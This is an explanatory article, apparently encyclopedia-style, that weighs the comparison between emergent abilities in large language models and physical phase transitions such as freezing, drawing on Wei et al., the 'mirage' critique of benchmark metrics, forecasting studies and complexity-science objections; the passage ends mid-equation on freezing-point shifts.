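# Comparing emergent abilities in large language models to a physical phase transition

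## Where the comparison comes from and what it claims

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Companies have improved these models largely by making them bigger. Some abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, seem to be missing from small models and present in large ones, and researchers call these emergent abilities. Since 2022, many explainers in English and Chinese have compared the appearance of these abilities to a phase transition, the physics term for a change of state such as freezing. In the usual version, water stays liquid as it cools from 20°C to 1°C, then freezes at 0°C, and models likewise keep failing at a task as they grow, until they pass a certain size and can suddenly do it.

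"Size" here is shorthand for scale, which covers parameters, training data and training compute. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training data is the text it learns from, cut into tokens (words or parts of words). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

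The puzzle arises from a difference between two measures of how good a model is. One is pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of unseen text. It is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39; at one half, the loss is 0.69. Loss falls smoothly as scale grows, along fitted curves called scaling laws. Wei and Tay (2022) report in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* that this holds over more than seven orders of magnitude.

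The other measure is the score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Testers often use few-shot prompting, where they put a few solved examples before the question and the model continues the text, with no further training. A model that guesses will get about 25% on four-option questions and close to nothing on sums. On some benchmarks, scores stay at the level of guessing over a wide range of scales, while loss falls steadily, and then begin a climb that people compare to freezing.

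### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Physicists describe a phase transition with two quantities. The control parameter is what an experimenter varies, such as temperature or pressure. The order parameter distinguishes one phase from the other. For a magnet, it is the magnetisation, which measures how closely the atoms' magnetic moments line up. For a liquid and its vapour, it is the difference in density.

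Freezing is a first-order transition, meaning that some property jumps. At 0°C and ordinary pressure, water's density drops from about 1,000 to 917 kilograms per cubic metre as the molecules lock into a lattice. Each kilogram also gives off about 334 kilojoules of latent heat, and the mixture stays at 0°C until all the water has frozen. The stable phase at a given temperature and pressure is the one with the lowest free energy, G. Ice and liquid water each have a curve of G against temperature, and the curves cross at 0°C. G is continuous there, but its slope changes abruptly. Since entropy is S = −∂G/∂T and volume is V = ∂G/∂P, both jump, and the latent heat is L = TΔS.

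Other transitions are continuous. As iron heats up, its magnetisation falls gradually, reaching zero at about 770°C with no latent heat. Just below this temperature, T_c, the magnetisation is proportional to (T_c − T)^β, with β a little over one third, so the curve steepens until it reaches zero. The transition has an exact temperature even though the magnetisation never jumps.

At the critical point, the difference between a liquid and its vapour disappears. At 100°C and ordinary pressure, boiling water is about 1,600 times as dense as the steam coming off it. At higher pressures, water boils at a higher temperature, where the liquid is less dense and the steam is denser, until the two densities become equal. IAPWS, the international association that sets reference values for the properties of water and steam, puts this point at 647.096 K (about 374°C) and 22.064 megapascals, about 218 times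 atmospheric pressure. Liquid and vapour there both have a density of 322 kilograms per cubic metre, and the latent heat is zero. Water taken around the critical point, at still higher pressure, can change from liquid to vapour without boiling.

The popular version, in which a model reaches a "critical point" and "freezes", combines two separate phenomena. Water freezes hundreds of degrees below its critical point. The jump between liquid and vapour also disappears at the critical point, which further weakens the analogy. No one has found a separate critical point for freezing. A crystal has a regular lattice and a liquid has none, so the difference between them cannot fade out the way the difference between liquid and vapour does.

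The term "critical point" is easy to misread because it has both an everyday and a technical meaning. In ordinary English it can be any moment when a situation is about to change. The Chinese word 临界点 is likewise both an ordinary word for a threshold and the technical term for the end of the boiling curve. Even physicists use it loosely. In *人工智能在核技术领域的应用* ("Applications of AI in Nuclear Technology"), a talk from the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing, Jiao Yi (焦毅, 2025) said that "we are at a 临界点" because classical control theory and human experience are no longer enough to run the next generation of accelerators. That remark is clearly not about thermodynamics, but a reader might well take 临界点 in its technical sense if it appeared next to 相变 ("phase transition").

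### The paper behind the comparison

The language-model version comes from a single survey, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell also credit it with introducing the idea. The survey's sixteen authors, most of them at Google, collected published results and looked for a pattern, without training any new models.

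"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) calls an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper adapted the general idea, that a change in quantity can bring about a change in kind, from Jacob Steinhardt's January 2022 blog post *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*. Steinhardt took it from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of particles have properties that nobody could work out by studying the particles one at a time.

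Steinhardt's post uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from more of something, whether sudden or gradual, and "phase transition" only for the sudden cases. Later writers mostly lost this distinction. Packing uranium together until it sets off a chain reaction is sudden, while the division of labour in a growing town is gradual. The post also lists water as an example of emergence, but for its wetness, which no single molecule has, rather than for freezing.

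Read literally, the definition in Wei and colleagues' survey does not require a jump either. An ability could develop gradually over a thousandfold increase in scale and still qualify, because it would be absent in the smallest models and present in the largest. A few lines later, they do describe a jump, in which performance on a graph stays near random until "a certain critical threshold of scale" and then rises well above random. They write that this "is also known as a *phase transition*", which they explain as a dramatic change in overall behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. Their explanation is based on surprise and includes no order parameter or latent heat.

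Wei and colleagues cite a 1987 paper by Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, "Phase transitions in artificial intelligence systems", for the term. Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed this line of research, which applied the physics of phase transitions to earlier kinds of AI. It studied heuristic search (programs that explore a tree of options using rules of thumb) and networks in which activation spreads from node to node. The researchers wrote mathematical models with explicit parameters and ran simulations, which showed the behaviour diverging at particular parameter values. Wei and colleagues borrowed the name but did not build a model of that kind for language models.

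They did have many cases. The table lists some of them, with the scale at which each ability first appeared. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models, and Gopher and Chinchilla come from DeepMind.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Toxicity classification | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
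| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems, with a prompt that elicits intermediate steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 26 topics | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

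MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from mathematics to law. Averaged over the subjects, models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion clearly did better. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 scored at chance on it. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different architecture at a similar size. Google then scaled PaLM, which shares GPT-3's basic design, from 62 to 540 billion parameters, and the score rose well above chance, so a different architecture was not needed.

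Each of these numbers is the scale of the first *tested* model that succeeded, and the gaps between tested models are large. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a nearly 14-fold increase in compute. Gopher has none between 7.1 and 280 billion, an increase of more than 40-fold, and compute rises more than 60-fold between Chinchilla's two largest versions. On MMLU, the evidence for Gopher and Chinchilla is therefore one model at chance and the next far above it, which shows that performance rose but not how quickly or at what scale.

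Emergent abilities were also a minority. Wei and colleagues sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collaborative benchmark, by the shape of their scaling curves. Two of them did this by hand, because what counts as "near-random" is partly a judgement call. They classed 67 tasks, about a third, as emergent. Nearly as many improved smoothly, and dozens more stayed flat for every model. The emergent group includes "modified arithmetic", while "simple arithmetic" is in the smooth group.

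The paper doesn't mention water, ice or freezing, and neither does the blog post in which Wei and Tay presented it to a wider public in November 2022. In the post, they write of "a specific scale threshold" and don't mention phase transitions.

### How the water got in

Quanta Magazine's *How Complex Wholes Emerge From Simple Parts* (2018) used freezing to explain emergence in general, years before people argued about language models. Water freezes at 0°C because its molecules have slowed down enough for the forces between them to settle into a new balance, not because they suddenly become stickier. The magazine reported that scientists find this comparison so useful that they often describe emergent phenomena as phase changes. Once a paper had used "emergent" and "phase transition" together, a writer who needed an example could easily have found this one.

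Press coverage picked up the term "phase transition" before the comparison to freezing water. In August 2022, TechTalks' *AI scientists are studying the "emergent" abilities of large language models* reported that the researchers had "looked for phase transitions". In February 2024, Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* mentioned that researchers had likened the jumps to liquid water freezing. That article was mainly about a study arguing that the jumps depend on how one measures them.

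After that, the comparison became common. *Understanding Emergent Behavior in Large Language Models*, an April 2025 blog post from the software company Adaline, compares the way models change at certain sizes to water freezing. *Why do LLMs have emergent properties?*, on the mathematician John D. Cook's website, uses melting instead, saying that ice just below its melting point "suddenly becomes drinkable" when warmed slightly. Brain Drip's *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, an undated page for learners, uses boiling and calls 100°C "a critical threshold".

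The fullest version of the comparison is on a personal site, Luke a Pro. According to the site, models with 1 billion parameters can barely reason in several steps, models with 10 billion are a little better, and past 100 billion it is "like a switch was flipped", with scores going from 0% to 5% to 90%. The site compares this to water, which hardly changes as it cools from 20°C to 1°C, then freezes at 0°C. The evidence is less tidy. The thresholds in Wei and colleagues' list range from 40 million to 540 billion parameters, and the rises they report can be much smaller. On TruthfulQA, a test built from questions that invite common misconceptions, the largest Gopher model scored a little more than 20% above chance.

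Some of the confusion comes from the word "emergence" itself. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates two senses. In the broad sense, everything a neural network can do is emergent, because engineers design only its basic structure and training procedure, then discover what it can do. In the newer, narrower sense, an ability is emergent if it appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. Only the narrow sense is comparable to freezing. Hardly anyone disputes that neural networks have emergent abilities in the broad sense, but people easily mistake evidence of this for evidence of sudden jumps.

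Chinese explainers give much the same account, but with an older idea behind it. The phrase 量变引起质变, "quantitative change brings about qualitative change", is a set formula of Marxist philosophy that Chinese pupils learn at school, usually illustrated with water. In *Dialectics of Nature*, Engels quotes Hegel on how the temperature of liquid water makes no difference to its state until it reaches the point where it turns to steam or ice. Engels adds the melting point of a metal, the freezing and boiling points of a liquid, and the critical point of a gas as further examples of such "nodal points". He was therefore already treating freezing and the critical point as instances of one law in the nineteenth century. The American version of the comparison also has a link to Marx, since Anderson closed "More Is Different" by crediting him with the idea that quantitative differences become qualitative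 ones.

Readers who grew up with that formula will find the language-model version familiar. *自监督学习中的相变现象* ("Phase Transitions in Self-Supervised Learning"), posted on Huawei Cloud's developer forum on 14 December 2025 under the pen name 江南清风起 (2025), opens under the heading 从量变到质变的智能涌现, "the emergence of intelligence, from quantitative to qualitative change". The writer then claims that intelligence does not grow linearly with model size but leaps "in the manner of a phase transition" (相变式跃迁) at a specific critical point (临界点).

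The same post then claims more than a likeness. The author writes that phase transitions in machine learning and in physics have 深刻的数学同构性, "a deep mathematical isomorphism", and follows this immediately with a block of Python code. An isomorphism is an exact, part-for-part correspondence that preserves structure. To support the claim, someone would have to identify the quantities in a language model that correspond to free energy and the order parameter, and show that they obey the same equations.

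Other Chinese pages make more modest claims. APIYI's *Emergent Abilities*, a glossary entry from a company that sells access to AI models, says that abilities appear once scale reaches a 临界点 ("critical point"), 类似物理学中的相变现象, "similar to the phenomenon of phase transition in physics". It also mentions that some of the jumps may only appear because of how abilities are measured. The entry is undated, but it cites results for OpenAI's o1 model, so it is from late 2024 at the earliest. An anonymous, undated set of notes, *Emergent Abilities*, simply says that emergence 可以用相变来描述, "can be described as a phase transition".

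A few researchers mean the comparison literally. *Phase-Transitional Scaling*, a research abstract from 2025, proposes a testable framework in which certain emergent abilities are phase transitions. It fits each ability with an S-shaped curve defined by a threshold and a sharpness, and reports that the shape held up in 47 of 48 comparisons across 12 abilities. But an S-curve is smooth, so its threshold marks the middle of a continuous rise rather than a break like the one at 0°C, when water freezes.

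### Three claims in one

Comparing emergent abilities to water turning to ice involves three claims: that there is a real jump, that the jump comes at a fixed threshold, and that the system reorganises inside. Some of these can be true without the others. For example, glass hardens from a liquid without a sharp jump in density, and a light switch jumps from off to on without reorganising inside the way a freezing liquid does.

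Comparing emergent abilities to a phase transition means claiming that the ability itself appears abruptly, not only the score. Wei and colleagues reported abrupt rises in scores on a range of benchmarks. They also warned that all-or-nothing scoring could make steady progress look sudden, so the jump may depend partly on the metric.

Popular accounts depart furthest from their source when they treat the threshold as fixed. Pure water at ordinary pressure always freezes at 0°C, so the comparison suggests that each ability also appears at a set scale. Wei and colleagues rejected this. They wrote that the scale at which an ability appears "is not an immutable property of the ability", and that better data or training could lower it. Their own examples support this, since thresholds differ between model families. GPT-3 began to pass an arithmetic benchmark at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA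 needed 68 billion to do the same.

The comparison also suggests that a model reorganises internally when it gains an ability, as water molecules take up a new arrangement when water freezes. Wei and colleagues did not claim this, and wrote that there were "few compelling explanations" for why abilities emerge as they do. The APIYI entry does claim it, citing research on multi-digit arithmetic in which a key change appears at around the tenth layer of a network. But layers are successive stages of a single model's calculation, so this change happens every time the model works out a sum. It doesn't show whether a larger model is organised differently inside from a smaller one. Benchmark scores can't show this either, because they only record answers. To find out, researchers have to examine the inner workings of the networks, preferably during training.

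## How a choice of metric can turn steady progress into a jump

A benchmark score depends on the model's answers and on the rule for marking them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the marking rule produces many of the reported jumps. They argued that models improve steadily as they grow, but certain metrics make this improvement look like a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb. They question whether the change is sharp and unpredictable, the features that make people think of freezing water, but they don't deny that large models can do things that small ones can't.

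### From falling loss to a steep score

The argument starts from a scaling law. For a family of models with different numbers of parameters, N, Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so a larger N gives a smaller loss. The exact form is only an illustration, and the argument works for any loss that falls smoothly. Since loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, it follows that

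p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which rises smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right. If the model's chance of getting each token right doesn't depend on the others, its chance of getting all of them right is

accuracy(N) ≈ p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α)

An alternative is token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. This is roughly the number of wrong tokens:

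edit distance(N) ≈ L(1 − p)

The table compares the two for the same values of p.

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens | Average wrong tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 0.5 |

When a model improves from p = 0.5 to p = 0.7, its exact-match score on ten-token answers rises only from about 0.1% to 3%. An equal improvement, from 0.7 to 0.9, raises the score from 3% to 35%. The curve is steep but continuous. Its slope is Lp^(L−1), so with ten tokens an extra percentage point of p adds about 0.02 percentage points to the score at p = 0.5 and almost 4 at p = 0.9.

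*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites GPT-3 accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If the answer has three digits and each is equally hard, the per-digit accuracy is the cube root of these figures, or 22%, 43% and 93%. The jump from 8% to 80% then looks like the continuation of an earlier rise.

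Longer answers don't make the curve steeper, though. These graphs plot scale on a logarithmic axis, so changing L shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its shape. The steepness depends on α, which is how fast the loss on the answers falls with scale. For accuracy to rise from 8% to 80%, that loss has to fall about elevenfold, and GPT-3's pretraining loss fell by far less between those two models. Exact match can therefore hide early progress, but it can't explain why a model improves so much faster at sums than at predicting text in general.

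Multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation because the answer is often a single token. The usual rule gives one point if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and zero otherwise. If a question has two options and the probability of the right one rises from 0.45 to 0.49 to 0.51 as models grow, the score goes from 0 to 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, goes from 0.30 to 0.26 to 0.24 (lower is better). The usual rule therefore creates a true jump on a single question. But a benchmark averages over many questions, and the average jumps only if models start getting many of them right at about the same scale.

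Small tests add to the effect. A model that gets one in a thousand ten-token answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so a weak ability can look absent. Wide gaps in scale between the tested models also make the climb look more sudden.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first retested GPT-3's arithmetic on the four models from the family that OpenAI offered at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After two solved examples, the models had to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Scored by exact match, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size. They also generated more test questions, and on this larger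 test every model scored above chance even by exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

This is good evidence that the small models' accuracy was not zero, but weaker evidence of smoothness, because each curve has only four points and the last two are for models that differ 26-fold in size. Berti and colleagues also object that the graph of the larger test plots accuracy on a logarithmic axis, which can make a large rise look gentle. For answers of three to five digits, accuracy still rose from below 10% to nearly 100%.

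The second test used BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if a jump is a property of the model, it should appear under any reasonable metric. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they calculated an "emergence score", which compares the total change in performance with the typical change from one model size to the next. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. They also checked a list of jumps that Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 survey, had labelled by hand. Those jumps appeared under only four metrics, and more than 92% of them appeared under just two, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

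That percentage is limited evidence, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, most jumps will fall under them whatever the cause. BIG-Bench also often scores a task in several ways, and the other metrics mostly showed no jump, which is stronger evidence. But Berti and colleagues think the threshold for a jump was too high. They report that it was an emergence score of 100, while four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5. Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared, but Berti and colleagues count only three rescored tasks.

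For the third test, they set out to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it, on a standard set of photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of pictures rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, and by that metric the same networks seemed to acquire the ability to rebuild pictures suddenly. They got a similar result with networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but each jump reported in a language model has to be checked separately to see whether the metric created it.

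### Objections and replies

Wei and colleagues had already run a check of this kind in 2022. They took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores seemed to jump and also measured the loss on the correct answers. For models of up to about 27 billion parameters, the scores stayed close to chance while the loss kept falling. The small models were improving in ways the scores didn't capture, as Schaeffer and colleagues would later argue.

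But Wei and colleagues did not think this fully explained the jumps. On the three tasks where the model wrote out an answer, the loss curve had an "elbow" at the point where the score jumped. On the three classification tasks, the probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together as models grew, then separated at the scale where accuracy rose. They also tried metrics that give partial credit for written answers, and the jumps remained. They concluded that a lack of partial credit was "at best an incomplete explanation", since jumps also occur on classification tasks, where answers can't be partly right.

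Schaeffer and colleagues have a fair answer to part of this objection. Multiple-choice grading also has a sharp cutoff, so scores on a classification task can jump even when the model doesn't have to produce a long answer. Some partial-credit metrics are also less smooth than they seem. BLEU, a common metric for translation, counts runs of up to four words that the model's answer shares with a reference answer. A perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, a small change in the error rate per token also changed BLEU sharply, so a jump in BLEU is poor evidence that the model itself improved abruptly.

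The elbow is harder to dismiss, because the argument starts from the premise that loss falls smoothly. Wei's 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* describes a task, converting text to or from the International Phonetic Alphabet, on which the loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. It also describes tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. The formula p^L can't produce that shape if p rises steadily.

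Other researchers also thought the paper explained only some of the jumps. Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the literature still showed discontinuities even with one-step predictions and continuous metrics. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University made a different point, that the paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so the next model's abilities remain unpredictable.

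### When only the whole answer counts

Wei's main reply was that exact match is often the metric people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but neither is useful, and any partial credit for them would be arbitrary. Edit distance can also be a strange measure of arithmetic. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where an answer of 2724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000.

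*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, compares emergence to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak nevertheless rejects the idea that all emergent abilities are a mirage, because much real reasoning requires getting many steps in a row right. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time, so a tiny improvement in each step turns an unreliable tool into a useful one.

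Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. Exact match is the better metric for deciding whether to trust a model with the accounts, but a poor one for judging whether the model itself changed abruptly, since the need for a perfect answer comes from the user. The comparison with freezing water is about a change in the model itself, so a jump that disappears when answers get partial credit doesn't support it, however much the jump matters in practice.

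It is also unclear how far the formula extends beyond tasks like arithmetic. Slides from a Stanford discussion of the paper, ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), question whether many abilities people care about depend smoothly on the probability of each token. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly treats the dispute as partly about what the metric means, because a continuous metric is informative only if its values correspond to some degree of mastery of the task.

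### Smooth does not mean predictable

A smooth metric would be most valuable if it let researchers forecast the jump in the metric they care about. Wei wrote in 2023 that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could do this. CSET similarly objects that researchers devised the smooth metrics only after seeing the jumps. Finding a smooth metric in advance would be much harder for a complicated task, such as helping someone plan a biological attack, than for addition.

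Rylan Schaeffer, the mirage paper's first author, later studied this problem with another group in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They followed individual questions from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks across five model families, starting from the log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer among all possible continuations. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this log-probability correlated strongly (above 0.75) with training compute for about 90% of questions. They then rescaled the probabilities so that only the listed options counted, which is a step towards the usual score. The share of questions with a strong correlation fell to 40%, and converting the probabilities into right-or-wrong marks weakened it further.

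Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it all goes to one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, and these probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right answer.

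This qualifies the 2023 result, because the Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, did not restore the lost predictability. A curve plotted with it can be smooth and still be hard to extrapolate.

Forecasting has since improved for some benchmarks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites DataDecide, a 2025 project that trained small models on 25 bodies of text. Continuous metrics based on probabilities made five well-known benchmarks, including MMLU, more than 80% predictable from runs that used 0.01% of the target compute. That partly answers Wei's challenge, but these are established benchmarks that researchers already know how to score, and the result doesn't help predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

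### How people reported the paper

The paper claims less than its reputation suggests. Its abstract concludes only that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models". In the limitations section, Schaeffer and colleagues write that nobody should read the paper as claiming that large language models "cannot display emergent abilities", but that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. They also accept that some abilities might really appear abruptly, for instance if the scaling law has a break. And they could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so they did not rescore those models' answers on tests such as MMLU and Word in Context.

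Retellings left out much of this caution, beginning with one from the researchers' own university. Stanford HAI titled its 2023 article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, without the question mark in the paper's title, and told readers that they needn't worry about "accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence". Tests on arithmetic and a few benchmark tasks can't support a conclusion that broad. Schaeffer added to the overstatement by telling Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

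The strong version reached the US Congress, where the House Science Committee wrote, according to CSET, that "rigorous statistical analysis" had "debunked" Wei and colleagues' paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a university textbook, contains a milder form of the same simplification. It describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested and explains the metric argument, but leaves out the replies to it.

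### How recent surveys judge the dispute

Berti and colleagues, whose updated survey includes work from 2026, are the most critical of the mirage argument. They accept that the metric affects the shape of the curve but reject the claim that the jumps disappear under a different metric. Some of their counterexamples are weak, such as a jump in French-to-English translation measured by BLEU, which is itself a sharp metric. Their better evidence comes from Du and colleagues (2024), who still found jumps on MMLU when they used the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice.

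A newer explanation from Zhao and colleagues (2026) doesn't fit either side. They trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random starting point. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had failed. The chance of success rose smoothly with size. A graph with one network per size can therefore show a sudden jump or a gentle rise, depending on luck. In a related experiment with language models and MMLU, separate groups still appeared under a continuous metric, so right-or-wrong scoring had not created them.

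Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This is weaker evidence against jumps than it seems, because thresholds differ between model families, and pooling many families would blur a jump even if each family had one.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the metric as the first thing to check and shows how a fixed cutoff can turn a smoothly rising score into a sudden jump. To be convincing, it argues, a jump should persist when the metric, the prompt or the subset of questions changes, and there should be evidence of a mechanism behind it. Berti and colleagues also ask for a mechanism, because neither a smooth nor an abrupt benchmark curve can settle the matter.

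## How far the physics of phase transitions fits language models

A phase transition has a control parameter, an order parameter, two phases and a transition point. The table lists these for freezing water, next to their closest equivalents in a language model. It also includes system size, which the popular comparison leaves out.

| Part | Freezing water | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Control parameter | Temperature, at a given pressure | Scale |
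| Order parameter | Regularity of the molecular arrangement | Benchmark score |
| Phases | Liquid and ice | Models without the ability and models with it |
| Transition point | 0°C at ordinary pressure | Threshold scale |
| System size | Number of molecules | No separate equivalent, because size is already the control parameter |

Benchmark scores are a poor match for a physical order parameter. Physicists can measure the magnetisation of a piece of iron in several ways and get the same answer, but a benchmark score depends on the marking rule. An average score can also hide changes. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and then improved steadily. At first these trends cancelled out,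 so the overall score stayed flat. Models with the same overall score can therefore be in different states.

The physicist Ross McKenzie's review *Emergence* (2025) says that researchers are struggling to agree on metrics that show clear discontinuities. Finding an order parameter is hard in physics too, and has sometimes led to a Nobel Prize, so language models might have one that nobody has found. The review also calls the phase transition "more than just a physics metaphor" and credits Wei and colleagues with making it rigorous. This credit is too generous, because their paper is a survey that identifies no order parameter.

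### Objections from complexity science

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell doubt that a language model's abilities have clear phases, partly because some jumps in performance become steady improvements under other metrics. They also object to treating scale as a control parameter like temperature, which is a single quantity. "Scale" can mean a large body of human writing whose tokens depend on one another, billions of parameters that change together during training, or both.

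The analogy allows for several control parameters. Water's state depends on temperature and pressure, so physicists draw its freezing points as a line on a graph of the two. Wei and colleagues warned that no single number captures a language model's scale, since Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took similar compute to train. Training data fits the analogy less well because its effect depends on its content as well as its amount. One degree of cooling is the same for any glass of water, but a billion tokens of computer code and a billion tokens of poetry teach a model different things.

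Even a real jump in accuracy wouldn't show that the network had reorganised. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only when it is complete. Suppose a sorting program fails every test because it lacks one loop. When a programmer adds the loop, the program passes them all, but the rest of the code is unchanged, so nothing has happened that resembles molecules locking into a lattice.

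"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" distinguishes two kinds of system. In a "knowledge-out" system, such as water, many simple and nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce complex structure. In a "knowledge-in" system, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, the parts adapt individually and take in structure from a complex environment. Ice gets its lattice from the forces between water molecules. A language model that can add was trained on many sums, so training may have programmed the ability into it.

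Krakauer and colleagues accept that knowledge-in systems can have emergent properties, and their examples include flocks of birds and networks that store memories. They ask for evidence of a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description of the system. They find one result by Guth and Ménard on double descent persuasive. In double descent, a network's test loss falls, rises and falls again as the network gets bigger. At the peak in test loss, the statistical pattern of the network's weights also changed qualitatively.

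A knowledge-in system can have a phase transition in the physicists' sense. McKenzie's review describes John Hopfield's model of memory, in which N simple neurons store P patterns in the connections between them. When there is little noise, the network recalls the patterns reliably until P reaches about 0.14N, after which it produces false memories. The contrast between the two kinds of system therefore doesn't rule out a phase transition in language models, but it does make a surprising ability weak evidence for one.

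### A threshold that moves

Water has a fixed freezing point at a given pressure, but the threshold for an ability can fall as training improves. Wei and colleagues report that a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks, while LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. PaLM had also used less training compute. They suggest that it may have had better data, including more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and that splitting numbers into separate digits may have helped. Nobody tested these explanations separately, because retraining the models would have cost too much.

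The threshold for following instructions fell even further. In one early study, training on written instructions helped only models with about 68 billion parameters or more, and made those with 8 billion or fewer perform worse. Another team later got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models. The drop from 68 billion is roughly fifty-fold, but the studies used different tests, so this figure is only a rough guide.

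A defender of the comparison could reply that freezing points move too. Pressure lowers water's freezing point, and so does salt. But physicists can calculate by how much. For pressure, the shift is

dT/dP = TΔV/L

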